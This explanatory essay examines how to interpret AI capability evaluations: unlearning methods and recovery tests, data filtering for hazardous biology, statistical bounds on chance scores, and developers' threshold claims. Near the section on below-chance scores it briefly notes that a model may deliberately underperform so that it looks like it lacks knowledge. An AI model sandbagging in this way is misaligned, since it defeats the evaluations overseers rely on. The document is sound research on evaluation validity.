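Suppose researchers alter only the part of the vector for *that* that seems to mark the singular, so that it marks the plural. If the model uses this information, its preference should move from *chair* towards *chairs*. A random change of the same size should have much less effect, and unrelated preferences should stay roughly the same. Without these checks, a weaker preference for *chair* might only mean that the researchers had damaged the model. If the preference doesn't change at all, the model may not use the information, or may have a second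 copy of it elsewhere.

Some evidence connects margins to parts of a model in this way. Li and Kim cite Zhang and colleagues (2024) and Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2025), who trace models' preferences on constructions such as subject-verb agreement to a small number of internal units. This is closer to what the causal definition requires, but it doesn't show that the general direction Li and Kim found contributes to those preferences. Testing that direction should be feasible, since other researchers already steer models' behaviour by adding vectors built in the same way.

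The effect of an intervention can also have more than one explanation. Cronbach and Meehl describe a study by Porteus, who found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain operations but no worse on ordinary verbal tests. He argued that the maze was therefore the better measure of planning, but this follows only if the operations had damaged planning. Similarly, if removing a unit from a language model lowers its agreement margins, the unit may encode whether the subject is singular or plural, or it may just help the model recognise common verbs. Testing the model on rare verbs, and on other words that depend on number, such as *themselves*, would help to separate the two explanations.

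## Claims that a capability has been removed

A drop in a model's score is also hard to interpret when researchers have trained the model to lose dangerous knowledge. This is a form of unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge or abilities but keeps the rest.

The usual evidence for successful unlearning is a pair of scores, one that falls and one that doesn't. Li and colleagues published an unlearning method together with the WMDP questions and tried it on Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model:

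| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% |
| MMLU (general academic subjects) | 58.5% | 57.0% |

Chance is 25%, so the model seems to have lost nearly all the dangerous knowledge and kept nearly everything else. Li and colleagues write that models with low WMDP scores "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use", although they accept that accuracy alone can't show complete removal. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) still use accuracy on WMDP and MMLU to judge new methods.

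This is an argument from failure, so it works only if nothing else could have lowered the score. At least four other things could:

- The model now ranks the options differently in this format, but could still use the knowledge in another.
- It avoids the letters A to D after a biology question, whatever they stand for.
- It has learned to refuse or to say "I don't know".
- It is too damaged to answer properly.

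The scoring makes these hard to tell apart. Li and colleagues took the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer, so even a model that would write only nonsense scores near 25%.

An average can also hide knowledge that remains in one part of a subject. Suppose a test covers 13 topics equally. A model that scores 25% on 12 of them and 90% on the other averages 30%, about the same as Zephyr's biology score. Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, estimated models' mastery of separate areas of cyberattack knowledge. Two unlearning methods lowered overall accuracy by similar amounts but left some areas, such as reconnaissance, less affected than the average suggested. Overall accuracy still tracked average mastery closely, with a correlation of 0.93, so it is a reasonable summary, though it can't reliably show how much knowledge remains in any one area.

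### How unlearning methods work

Most unlearning methods continue a model's training with two aims, which they combine in one quantity to minimise:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The retain loss rises when the model changes on ordinary text, and λ sets the weight of that loss. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) sorts twelve methods into three families.

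The first family pushes the model's predictions away from those of the original. The simplest version, gradient ascent, trains the model to make the unwanted text less probable, and often wrecks it. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is gentler:

forget loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−β × log(P_new / P_old))

Here P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the new and original models assign to the unwanted text, β is a positive constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks towards zero as P_new falls, so training then lowers it less strongly.

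The second family scrambles the model's internal activations. In representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which grew out of Li and colleagues' method, the forget loss is

forget loss = ‖h(x) − c × u‖²

where h(x) is the model's activations on the unwanted text, u is a random direction and c sets the size of the target. The model learns to process dangerous text as if it were noise.

The third family trains the model to refuse. It uses questions about the unwanted material, paired with answers like "I don't know".

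None of these losses measures what the model knows. Each can fall to a low value while the information stays in the weights.

### Two models at chance for different reasons

Fan and colleagues applied all twelve methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, using biosecurity text as the material to forget. They then tested the resulting models on WMDP in two ways. In one test, the model picked the letter of an answer. In the other, it wrote an answer, and a separate model judged whether that answer implied the correct one. The prompt included two examples of the answer format so that models wouldn't lose marks for formatting errors.

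NPO and RMU were almost level on multiple choice, at 0.28 and 0.27. They were further apart on written answers. These are the shares of answers that implied the correct one, according to two different judges:

| Model | Entailment model as judge | GPT-4o mini as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| RMU | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| IDK+AP (refusal) | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| DPO (refusal) | 0.24 | 0.25 |
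| ELM (refusal) | 0.38 | 0.31 |

NPO's score of 0.02 isn't a sign of clean removal, because a model that answers open questions with nonsense will score zero whatever information its weights contain. On a question about the risks of obtaining virus particles, for example, the original model correctly chose B, and the NPO and RMU models both chose D. When they had to write an answer, the NPO model repeated the string "@nate", and the RMU model wrote "it is not the way it is added by someone".

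Fan and colleagues also looked at the scores the models gave each answer letter before choosing one. NPO pushed all four scores down to similarly low values, well below those of the nonsense tokens the model preferred. RMU left the scores closer to the original ones but changed their order. Multiple-choice accuracy was the same for both models, even though the NPO model no longer favoured any of the letters and the RMU model favoured the wrong ones.

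The written scores also need some caution. In the example, the original model's written answer begins with "B.", which suggests that the options were still in the prompt. If so, a model that copied out an option at random would be right about a quarter of the time, and RMU's 0.16 would not be evidence that its knowledge survived. ELM's 0.38 is above that level, so its knowledge probably survived.

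The other half of the usual claim, that general ability holds, has the same weakness because it also tends to rest on multiple choice. Fan and colleagues describe NPO's general multiple-choice performance as comparable to that of methods like RMU, though its MMLU score was 0.46 against RMU's 0.60. The damage was much clearer in writing. They repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from Alibaba:

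| Test | NPO | RMU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP, multiple choice | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| WMDP, written answers | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| School maths problems, written answers | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Following instructions | 0.14 | 0.45 |

The two methods did about equally well judged by multiple-choice scores alone, but the NPO model couldn't solve a single school maths problem. That failure makes its written WMDP score of 0.28 surprising, and is another hint that some of the correct written answers were copied options.

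### Models that say "I don't know"

An explicit "I don't know" seems like better evidence of ignorance than a wrong letter. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested whether it is, using Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B. (The title refers to what they call dishonesty, which they define by a model's answers and not by any intention to deceive.)

They found that a model trained with IDK+AP, one of the refusal methods, often answered "I don't know" to open questions about the forgotten material but still had high accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The training had changed the model's written answers while leaving much of the knowledge available in multiple choice. Fan and colleagues' results fit this, since IDK+AP scored only 0.07 on written answers, and refusal methods were generally the worst at lowering multiple-choice accuracy.

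Gu and colleagues then added a fifth option, E, which read "I don't know". Models trained with NPO and similar methods chose it very often, but they chose E about as often when it read "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the options so that the added one could appear in any position, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the weather sentence 17.7% of the time, both close to the 20% expected by chance. The model had been choosing E because it was avoiding A to D, as Fan and colleagues' letter scores would suggest, and not because it recognised its own ignorance.

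RMU models refused only 1.4% of open questions about the forgotten material, slightly less than the original model, and tended to make up answers. Further training to refuse raised this to 63%, but the models refused both the first question and a follow-up in only 26% of cases. A refusal that disappears on a follow-up is weak evidence about what the model knows. A stable refusal would be more useful in practice, but it could just mean that the refusal training had worked better.

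### Damage to neighbouring subjects

MMLU covers nearly 60 subjects, so its average can hide large losses in subjects close to the removed capability. If two subjects each lose 30 points, the average falls by about one. Li and colleagues found that Zephyr's MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.5 points overall, but its scores on virology and computer security dropped sharply. The model lost introductory virology as well as dangerous knowledge.

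Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared three kinds of text: the target, neighbouring material that the model should keep, and unrelated text. Besides accuracy, they measured how much unlearning changed the model's sensitivity to each kind. For each parameter θᵢ, they calculated

Fᵢ = average over texts of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

where L measures how badly the model predicts a text. Fᵢ is large if a small change to that parameter would make a big difference to the prediction. They then compared the full list of sensitivities before and after unlearning:

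shift = ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖

If there are two parameters and their sensitivities change from (3, 4) to (3, 3.5), the difference has length 0.5 and the original vector has length 5, so the shift is 10%.

They tested twelve methods on four models. Three of those methods made WMDP accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B fall by roughly half, but the rest of their results differed:

| | RMU | Adaptive-RMU | Gradient ascent |
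| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of accuracy lost, target | 48% | 54% | 55% |
| Share of accuracy lost, neighbouring subjects | 28% | 49% | 57% |
| Shift in sensitivity, target | 7.1% | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| Shift in sensitivity, neighbouring text | 6.0% | 6.6% | 6.9% |
| Shift in sensitivity, unrelated text | 0.2% | 0.5% | 15.3% |
| Accuracy regained after retraining | 27 points | 30 points | About 1 point at most |

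Ataee and Triantafillou call RMU "partially localized" because its shift was larger on the target than on neighbouring text, and Adaptive-RMU "collateral dominant" because its shift was not larger on the target. But the differences behind these labels are within the margins of error. RMU's shift on neighbouring text was 6.0%, plus or minus 1.2 points, so it could easily have been as large as the shift on the target. The accuracy figures separate the two methods better.

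Gradient ascent is a clearer case. Its shift on unrelated text is also very uncertain, but the probability the model gave a typical token of ordinary text fell about a thousandfold. Gradient ascent had broken the model, which also explains why retraining restored so little accuracy. Retraining restored almost nothing after three other methods because those methods had hardly changed the model, so there was nothing to restore. Low recovery is therefore evidence of removal only if the model did lose the knowledge and can still learn.

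Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that the sensitivity measure doesn't show whether knowledge has been removed. A large shift could come from removing information, suppressing it or rerouting it. Across the twelve methods, the extra shift on the target was almost uncorrelated with the extra loss of accuracy on the target (−0.13). For now, the measure is better for flagging broken or unchanged models than for distinguishing removal from suppression.

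### Testing whether the knowledge comes back

Recovery tests address that last distinction by checking whether supposedly removed knowledge is easier to recover than to learn from scratch. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal without reference to the model's answers.

Their example is the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. Imagine training a model in two worlds that are identical except that in one of them the year was 1949, then unlearning the fact in both. The fact is gone if nobody could tell from the final weights which world they came from, except by luck. In symbols,

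I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the true answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, U(θ) is the weights afterwards, and I is the mutual information, or how much one tells us about the other. If the two years are equally likely and someone can work out the right one from the weights 90% of the time, the weights carry at least

1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

of information about the year, out of a possible 1. A successful recovery therefore shows that information remains. A failed one shows only that this particular attempt didn't find it.

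The obvious way to attempt a recovery is to train the model on the removed material and see how quickly its score rises. But this may teach the facts again, and it's hard to say how fast is suspiciously fast. Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by splitting the facts:

1. They choose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn all of them.
2. They retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
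3. They test it on the remaining fifth.

Retraining a model on the years of some events doesn't tell it the years of others. If it then gets the held-out years right, that information must already have been in its weights, and the retraining only undid whatever was hiding it.

They ran this test on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods, including RMU, and considered only versions that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on material they were meant to keep. The facts came from dates of 20th-century events, MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Their measure was

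recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

For everything the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88%.

That figure slightly overstates recovery, because guessing contributes to both accuracies. Suppose the original model scores 70% on four-option questions and the unlearned one 61.6%, a recovery rate of 88%. After correcting for guessing, the scores are 60% and 49%, and the rate is 81%. Without this correction, a model with no knowledge left would still have a recovery rate of 36%. Even so, most of the knowledge evidently survived.

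Two checks make the result more convincing. Deeb and Roger built a model to hide facts in its earlier layers. It scored 35% on those facts, and retraining brought its score back to 83%, so the test can find hidden knowledge. They also retrained a model that had never seen a set of made-up birthdays, and its accuracy on the held-out ones never rose above 31.2%, not far from chance.

The test doesn't always show recovery either. When the researchers taught a model the birthdays shortly before unlearning them, the recovery rate was under 35% for two of the three methods. Guessing would give about 25% if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. Those facts may have been mostly gone, perhaps because recent training is easier to reverse. Studies that teach a model facts just to unlearn them may therefore overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes knowledge from the original training.

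Deeb and Roger also tested the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had released, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. Li and colleagues had trained simple classifiers on their unlearned models' activations, and the classifiers picked the right answers barely more often than chance. They took this as a sign that the method did more than hide the information. The recovery suggests that the method largely just hid it, and that a failed classifier is poor evidence of removal.

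### Can the test supply the answers?

A recovery test is misleading if the retraining teaches the model something that helps with the held-out questions. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that this can happen. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the 200 fictitious authors in TOFU, a popular unlearning benchmark, and trained Phi-1.5 on up to 500 of the questions. Phi-1.5 is a small Microsoft model released before TOFU existed, so it couldn't have known anything about those authors beforehand, but its accuracy on the remaining questions still rose significantly.

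The questions must have contained shortcuts, such as a kind of option that tends to be right. If someone had "unlearned" TOFU from a model and then run this test, correct answers that came from the shortcuts would have looked like recovered knowledge.

Deeb and Roger divide by the original model's accuracy, but this doesn't correct for shortcuts. If the original model scores 70% and shortcuts alone give 45% accuracy, a model with no knowledge left has a recovery rate of 64%. The proper comparison is with a model that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger made that comparison for the birthdays but not for WMDP, where it would require a model trained without the relevant data. Some of the recovery on WMDP could therefore come from shortcuts, though they would have to be very effective to explain a rate of 88%.

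Feng and colleagues make a similar objection to tests that search for a prompt that brings the knowledge back. Łucki and colleagues had found a 100-token string that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP biology to nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

while the correct answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions come to

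1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

So the string is long enough that it could contain the answers itself. But the search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits, so the string is very unlikely to contain the answers to the other 1,290.

To support the objection, Feng and colleagues found a string that raised an ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They developed it on a copy of the model that had memorised the test, so the string may have supplied some of the answers. But the ordinary model had never been through unlearning, and the string may only have helped it use information it already contained.

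Their objection about format is stronger. After retraining, unlearned models regained their accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but not when they compared those of the answers' text, especially for NPO. The prompts showed the same pattern, with scores of 53.9% by letter and 26.3% for written answers. A score of 53.9% is still well above chance, so the model probably had some information about the answers. But it is much stronger evidence that the model can choose the right answer than that it can write it.

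Some tests avoid the first objection because their training data doesn't teach the relevant facts. In Fan and colleagues' experiments with Qwen, the NPO model's WMDP score rose from 0.36 to 0.60 after training on school maths, and to 0.70 after training on sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other. Neither kind of data teaches biosecurity, so the knowledge had very likely survived in the model. The RMU model's score barely changed, rising from 0.32 to at most 0.36.

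Storing a model's weights less precisely can't add facts. When Fan and colleagues did this to a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, its score on questions about the books rose from 2.1 to 30.3. The same change made no difference to NPO's score on WMDP.

Łucki and colleagues report a more striking case, which Feng and colleagues cite as evidence of weak unlearning. A model unlearned with RMU scored 29.9% on WMDP biology. After training on five examples of material it was supposed to keep, it scored 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Five examples can't teach the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the model must have retained much of the knowledge after unlearning.

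### What a removal claim needs

"The model has unlearned this" can mean that the model no longer chooses the right answer, that it no longer produces it, or that nobody can recover it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes between suppressed behaviour, weakened internal information and true removal.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | RMU so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
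| Not chosen | Accuracy near chance in every part of the subject and with the options shuffled, while neighbouring subjects hold up | Near chance on average, with losses in neighbouring subjects |
| Not produced | Few correct written answers with no options shown, however someone asks, from a model that still writes well about other things | Fewer correct answers, but some doubt about the test |
| Not recoverable | No more recovery than in a model that never had the knowledge, from a model that can still learn | Most of the knowledge comes back |

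For the second claim, the wording of the questions matters as much as their number. In *Generative Model Unlearning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recommend looking at both the average result and the worst result over a stated range of ways to ask. Suppose a model gives the forbidden answer 1% of the time for nine phrasings and 40% of the time for a tenth. The average is 4.9%, but anyone who finds the tenth phrasing gets the answer in two attempts out of five.

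How strong the claim has to be depends on what access people have to the model. If a company keeps the weights private and users can only send the model questions, "not produced" may be enough, provided it holds for determined users as well as casual ones. If the weights are public, anyone can train the model further, and only "not recoverable" offers much protection. Deeb and Roger point out that safety doesn't strictly require complete removal, since making the knowledge hard enough to reach would also work. But that difficulty is hard to measure, and researchers have overestimated it before.

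Even the strongest recovery tests apply only to facts. Deeb and Roger's design depends on splitting the removed material into pieces, so that learning one doesn't help a model learn the others, and they had to leave out WMDP questions that tested skills. Programming can't be split that way, because practice on one problem helps with the next. If a retrained model writes good code again, this test can't show whether it has recovered the old skill or learned a new one.

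## Claims that a capability is absent

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data instead of removing the knowledge after training. If this works, the model never learns the material, and a recovery test has nothing to recover. But the evidence that it worked is still a low score, which can have other causes.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with hazardous biology. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering the text. The strong filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a final stage with more scientific text. The weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier checked the flagged documents and let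 about half of them back in.

In tests on labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the documents on hazardous biology. Around half of what it flagged was harmless, so the filters also removed a lot of ordinary science. The filtered models still did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. All the models have the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, so differences between their scores should come mainly from what the filters removed.

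### Auditing the questions

Before measuring the models' knowledge with WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues checked how well a model could score without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46%.

They also gave three larger models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3's training data ends in December 2023, a few months before WMDP came out, so it can't have memorised the answers.

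All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, whereas independent guessing would produce about 20 such questions. One of the 405 asks what an enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate, and the right option is the longest of the four and the only one that begins "It replicates". O'Brien and colleagues set the 405 aside and treated the remaining 868 as the fairer test.

| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
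| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 set aside | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The remaining 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |

(The strong filter's scores on the two subsets imply 39.3% overall, so one of its three figures must be slightly off.)

The strong filter lowered the model's score by 24 points on the 405 questions but by only 8.5 on the others. If shortcuts like length were the only way to answer the 405, leaving out biology papers should have barely changed the model's score on them. Knowledge probably helps on many of them too, because someone who knows virology can often spot the one true statement among four without seeing the question. By setting the 405 aside, O'Brien and colleagues probably excluded some valid evidence.

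The remaining 868 questions also contain some shortcuts. Llama 3.3 got about 696 of the 1,273 right from the options alone. Subtracting the 405 leaves 291 out of 868, or 34%. The same calculation gives 29% for Llama 4 Scout and 27% for OLMo 2. Blind guessing would give about 24%, slightly below the usual chance level because setting aside the 405 also removed some lucky guesses.

### How much the filtered model knows

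On the 868 questions, the correction for guessing gives

unfiltered: k = (0.432 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 24%

strong filter: k = (0.347 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 13%

This suggests that the unfiltered model knows about a quarter of the answers and that the filter prevented it from learning about half of those. But the formula assumes that a model scores 25% on questions it can't answer. Suppose that shortcuts raise this to 33.5%, Llama 3.3's score without the questions. Then

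unfiltered: k = (0.432 − 0.335) / 0.665 ≈ 15%

strong filter: k = (0.347 − 0.335) / 0.665 ≈ 2%

Now the filter seems to have kept out nearly all the knowledge. The two calculations use the same scores and differ only in their assumption about shortcuts. The true amount kept out is probably between the two estimates, since a model ten times smaller may be worse at finding shortcuts and Llama 3.3 may have used some biology to choose among the options. A better baseline would be the filtered model's own score with the questions hidden.

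Two other experiments suggest that shortcuts matter. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite papers on hazardous biology with false details, then mixed the results into the training of filtered models. This often raised the models' scores, although the papers couldn't have supplied true answers unless some true details survived the rewriting. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit cues in the options. In the other experiment, the researchers searched for changes to a model's internal activations that would make it answer 32 practice questions correctly. The changes also raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores on other questions, but not their cloze scores.

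### Other explanations for the low score

The filters may have removed exam-style text along with the biology, so the models may have had less training on multiple-choice questions. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice items, after removing any that mentioned the listed terms. Both models gained about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed just under 10 points. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore explains little of the weakly filtered model's low score. The strongly filtered model wasn't tested this way, but its main training was the same and there is no obvious reason to expect a different result.

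Under cloze scoring, which rules out shortcuts that depend on comparing the options, the filtered models were at chance. A score at chance means little unless a model with the knowledge would have scored higher. The unfiltered model scored only 36.3% on the 1,076 questions that suit this format, or 15% after the correction for guessing. Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 36.2% on them, although it got 52.4% on the 868 multiple-choice questions, which corrects to 37%. Some of that difference may come from shortcuts that remain in multiple choice. The rest is probably knowledge that cloze scoring misses, for example because the model would word the right answer differently. The result therefore shows that the filtered models lost the knowledge this test can detect, which is only part of what a model knows.

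Further training gives stronger evidence that a capability is absent. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology text, and the filtered models improved much more slowly than models with safeguards added after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text. We would expect these results if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering keeps the model from learning it.

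The results also help interpret recovery tests on other models, because they show how slowly a model learns this material when it is new to the model. Still, 10,000 steps isn't many for someone who already has the hardware and the text. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle would be collecting good text, and they note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

The filtered models lack stored facts, but they can use such facts when a prompt supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. So a model that fails WMDP could still be useful to someone who connects it to a search engine. The researchers reply that such a person could also read the search results without the model's help. This is a fair point when the person needs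 to look up a fact, but less so when they need to understand twenty technical papers and work out how they fit together.

### What a score at chance can rule out

Reports of a missing capability often say that a score was "not significantly different from chance". A short test can easily produce this result even when the model has some of the capability. With 20 four-option questions, a model needs at least 9 right answers for a significant result at the 5% level. A model that can answer a fifth of the questions and picks at random on the rest will get 8 right on average, and it will score below 9 about 60% of the time.

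A more useful report gives an upper bound, the largest amount of knowledge that the result leaves plausible. If a model scores 25% on 868 questions, the standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 868) ≈ 1.5 points

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far, or about 3 points either side. At the top of the interval, the model scores 27.9%. The correction for guessing turns this into

k = (0.279 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 4%

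So a model could score exactly at chance and still have learned the answers to about 33 of the questions. Whether that number is low enough to call the capability absent depends on the claim, and researchers should set a limit before they see the score. The strongly filtered model scored 34.7% on these questions, more than six standard errors above the 25% expected by chance, so it has learned some of the subject matter, some shortcuts, or both.

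In a production test, the bound is easy to work out when a model never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, it fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

After 100 failures, the success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, a user who can recognise a good answer would need only about 33 attempts on average to get one.

These bounds account only for luck, not for an unsuitable format or a better prompt that nobody tried. They also describe an average, so all 33 known answers could be in one of WMDP's six biology topics.

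A score well below chance is a different matter. Suppose a model gets 10% of the 868 questions right, or 87 where blind guessing would give 217. That is ten standard errors too low, so something must be steering the model away from the right answers. If it avoids every answer it knows and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is p = (1 − k)/4, which gives

k = 1 − 4p = 60%

Clinicians use similar reasoning to detect people who fake memory loss, since someone who remembers nothing should still get about half of a set of two-option questions right. On WMDP, though, a model can score below chance without knowing any biology. The longest option is right 46% of the time, so a model that always avoided it and picked at random among the other three would score 18%. A score below chance is therefore good evidence of knowledge only if the questions don't contain cues like this. A model may also deliberately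 underperform by answering at random, and its score will then look like that of a model that lacks the knowledge.

### How developers rule capabilities out

AI companies sometimes claim that a model lacks a capability in the safety reports they publish with new models. These claims usually concern a threshold, such as being able to give serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon.

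In 2025, several companies said they could no longer make this claim with confidence. O'Brien and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's warning that its models might reach such a threshold within months, and OpenAI's decision to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 reports tests using knowledge questions, long written virology tasks, expert attempts to elicit dangerous help, and trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a weapon. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

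Knowledge questions can support a claim of absence if the real task is impossible without the knowledge. A model that doesn't know basic virology, and has no way to look it up, can't guide someone through advanced work. Developers can't make this argument once models get nearly everything right, which had happened with many of Anthropic's tests by early 2026, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview. A high score doesn't show that the model could help with a weapon, but the developer loses the most easily obtained evidence that the model couldn't.

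Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic assumed that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and judged it no riskier than the earlier Mythos 5. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic also treats that model as having reached CB-1. So the claim of absence now applies only to CB-2.

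Comparing a model with an earlier one is reasonable when the two are similar, but the comparison can be only as reliable as the earlier assessment. If each model is slightly more capable than the one before, a later model could also cross a threshold without any single step looking important.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic relied heavily on exercises with human experts. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants worked with the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and wrote reports for graders to assess.

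| Result | What it suggests about CB-2 |
| --- | --- |
| No report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Not reached |
| The model misjudged how new ideas were and which technical details mattered | Not reached |
| Graders thought the work would take 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 | Closer than before |
| 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have done the task in 16 hours without it | Substantial help |

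These are demanding production tests, much closer to the capability than multiple choice is, but the results are mixed. If a working day is eight hours, the graders' estimate implies that the model cut 120 hours of work to 16. The case against CB-2 therefore depends on the low feasibility scores and the model's poor judgement, not on a failure to speed experts up.

The feasibility scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. The teams had trouble with the software around the model, which Anthropic says didn't necessarily reflect the model's ability. These problems are a task demand, and a team with better tools might have scored higher. Even if ten reports all scored 3 or less, up to about a quarter of future reports from similar teams could score higher. The estimates of time saved are opinions, because no group did the same tasks without the model.

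Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't reached CB-2, but wants to know what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. Without a limit set in advance, Anthropic could call almost any score too low to matter. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before release. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the previous version, Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic depends on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test it could find was from May 2026.

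Which version of a model a company tests also matters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. A refusal from Fable is no evidence that the model lacks an ability, so a claim of absence must be based on tests of Mythos.

### A reduction in hacking ability

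The Chinese company Moonshot made a more modest claim about Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks as reduced, not absent. Moonshot removed security-related data from two later stages of training and kept ordinary coding tasks.

It then compared the result with a version trained on the full data. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the test. The model gets a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has to use the flaw to run code of its own choosing. It has three attempts at each task. These are the shares of tasks solved, as Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026):

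| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The tasks don't list answer options and lucky guesses are very unlikely, so a high score is strong evidence that the model can do them. Like O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, the comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro also has the advantage of showing what removing the data did. Maier suggests that other developers could report the same comparison.

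The size of the reduction depends on the number of attempts. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that solves 81.0% of tasks in three attempts would solve 42% in one, and a model that solves 90.5% in three would solve 54% in one. The gap would shrink from 12 points with one attempt to 9.5 with three and almost nothing with ten. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the gap wouldn't close that fast, but an attacker who kept trying would notice the reduction less than the headline figures suggest.

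Filtering probably did less here than in *Deep Ignorance* for two reasons. First, Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about security. Second, O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, whereas hacking is mostly a skill that overlaps with ordinary programming. A model that is very good at finding bugs has learned much of what it needs to exploit them, even without being shown an attack.

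### High scores without practical help

All these tests measure the model, or a few experts working with it. For weapons, people have often worried more that a model could help those with little training. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help novices in a real laboratory. They note that the best models already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting, but these tests don't show whether a beginner can get useful help from a model and act on it. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

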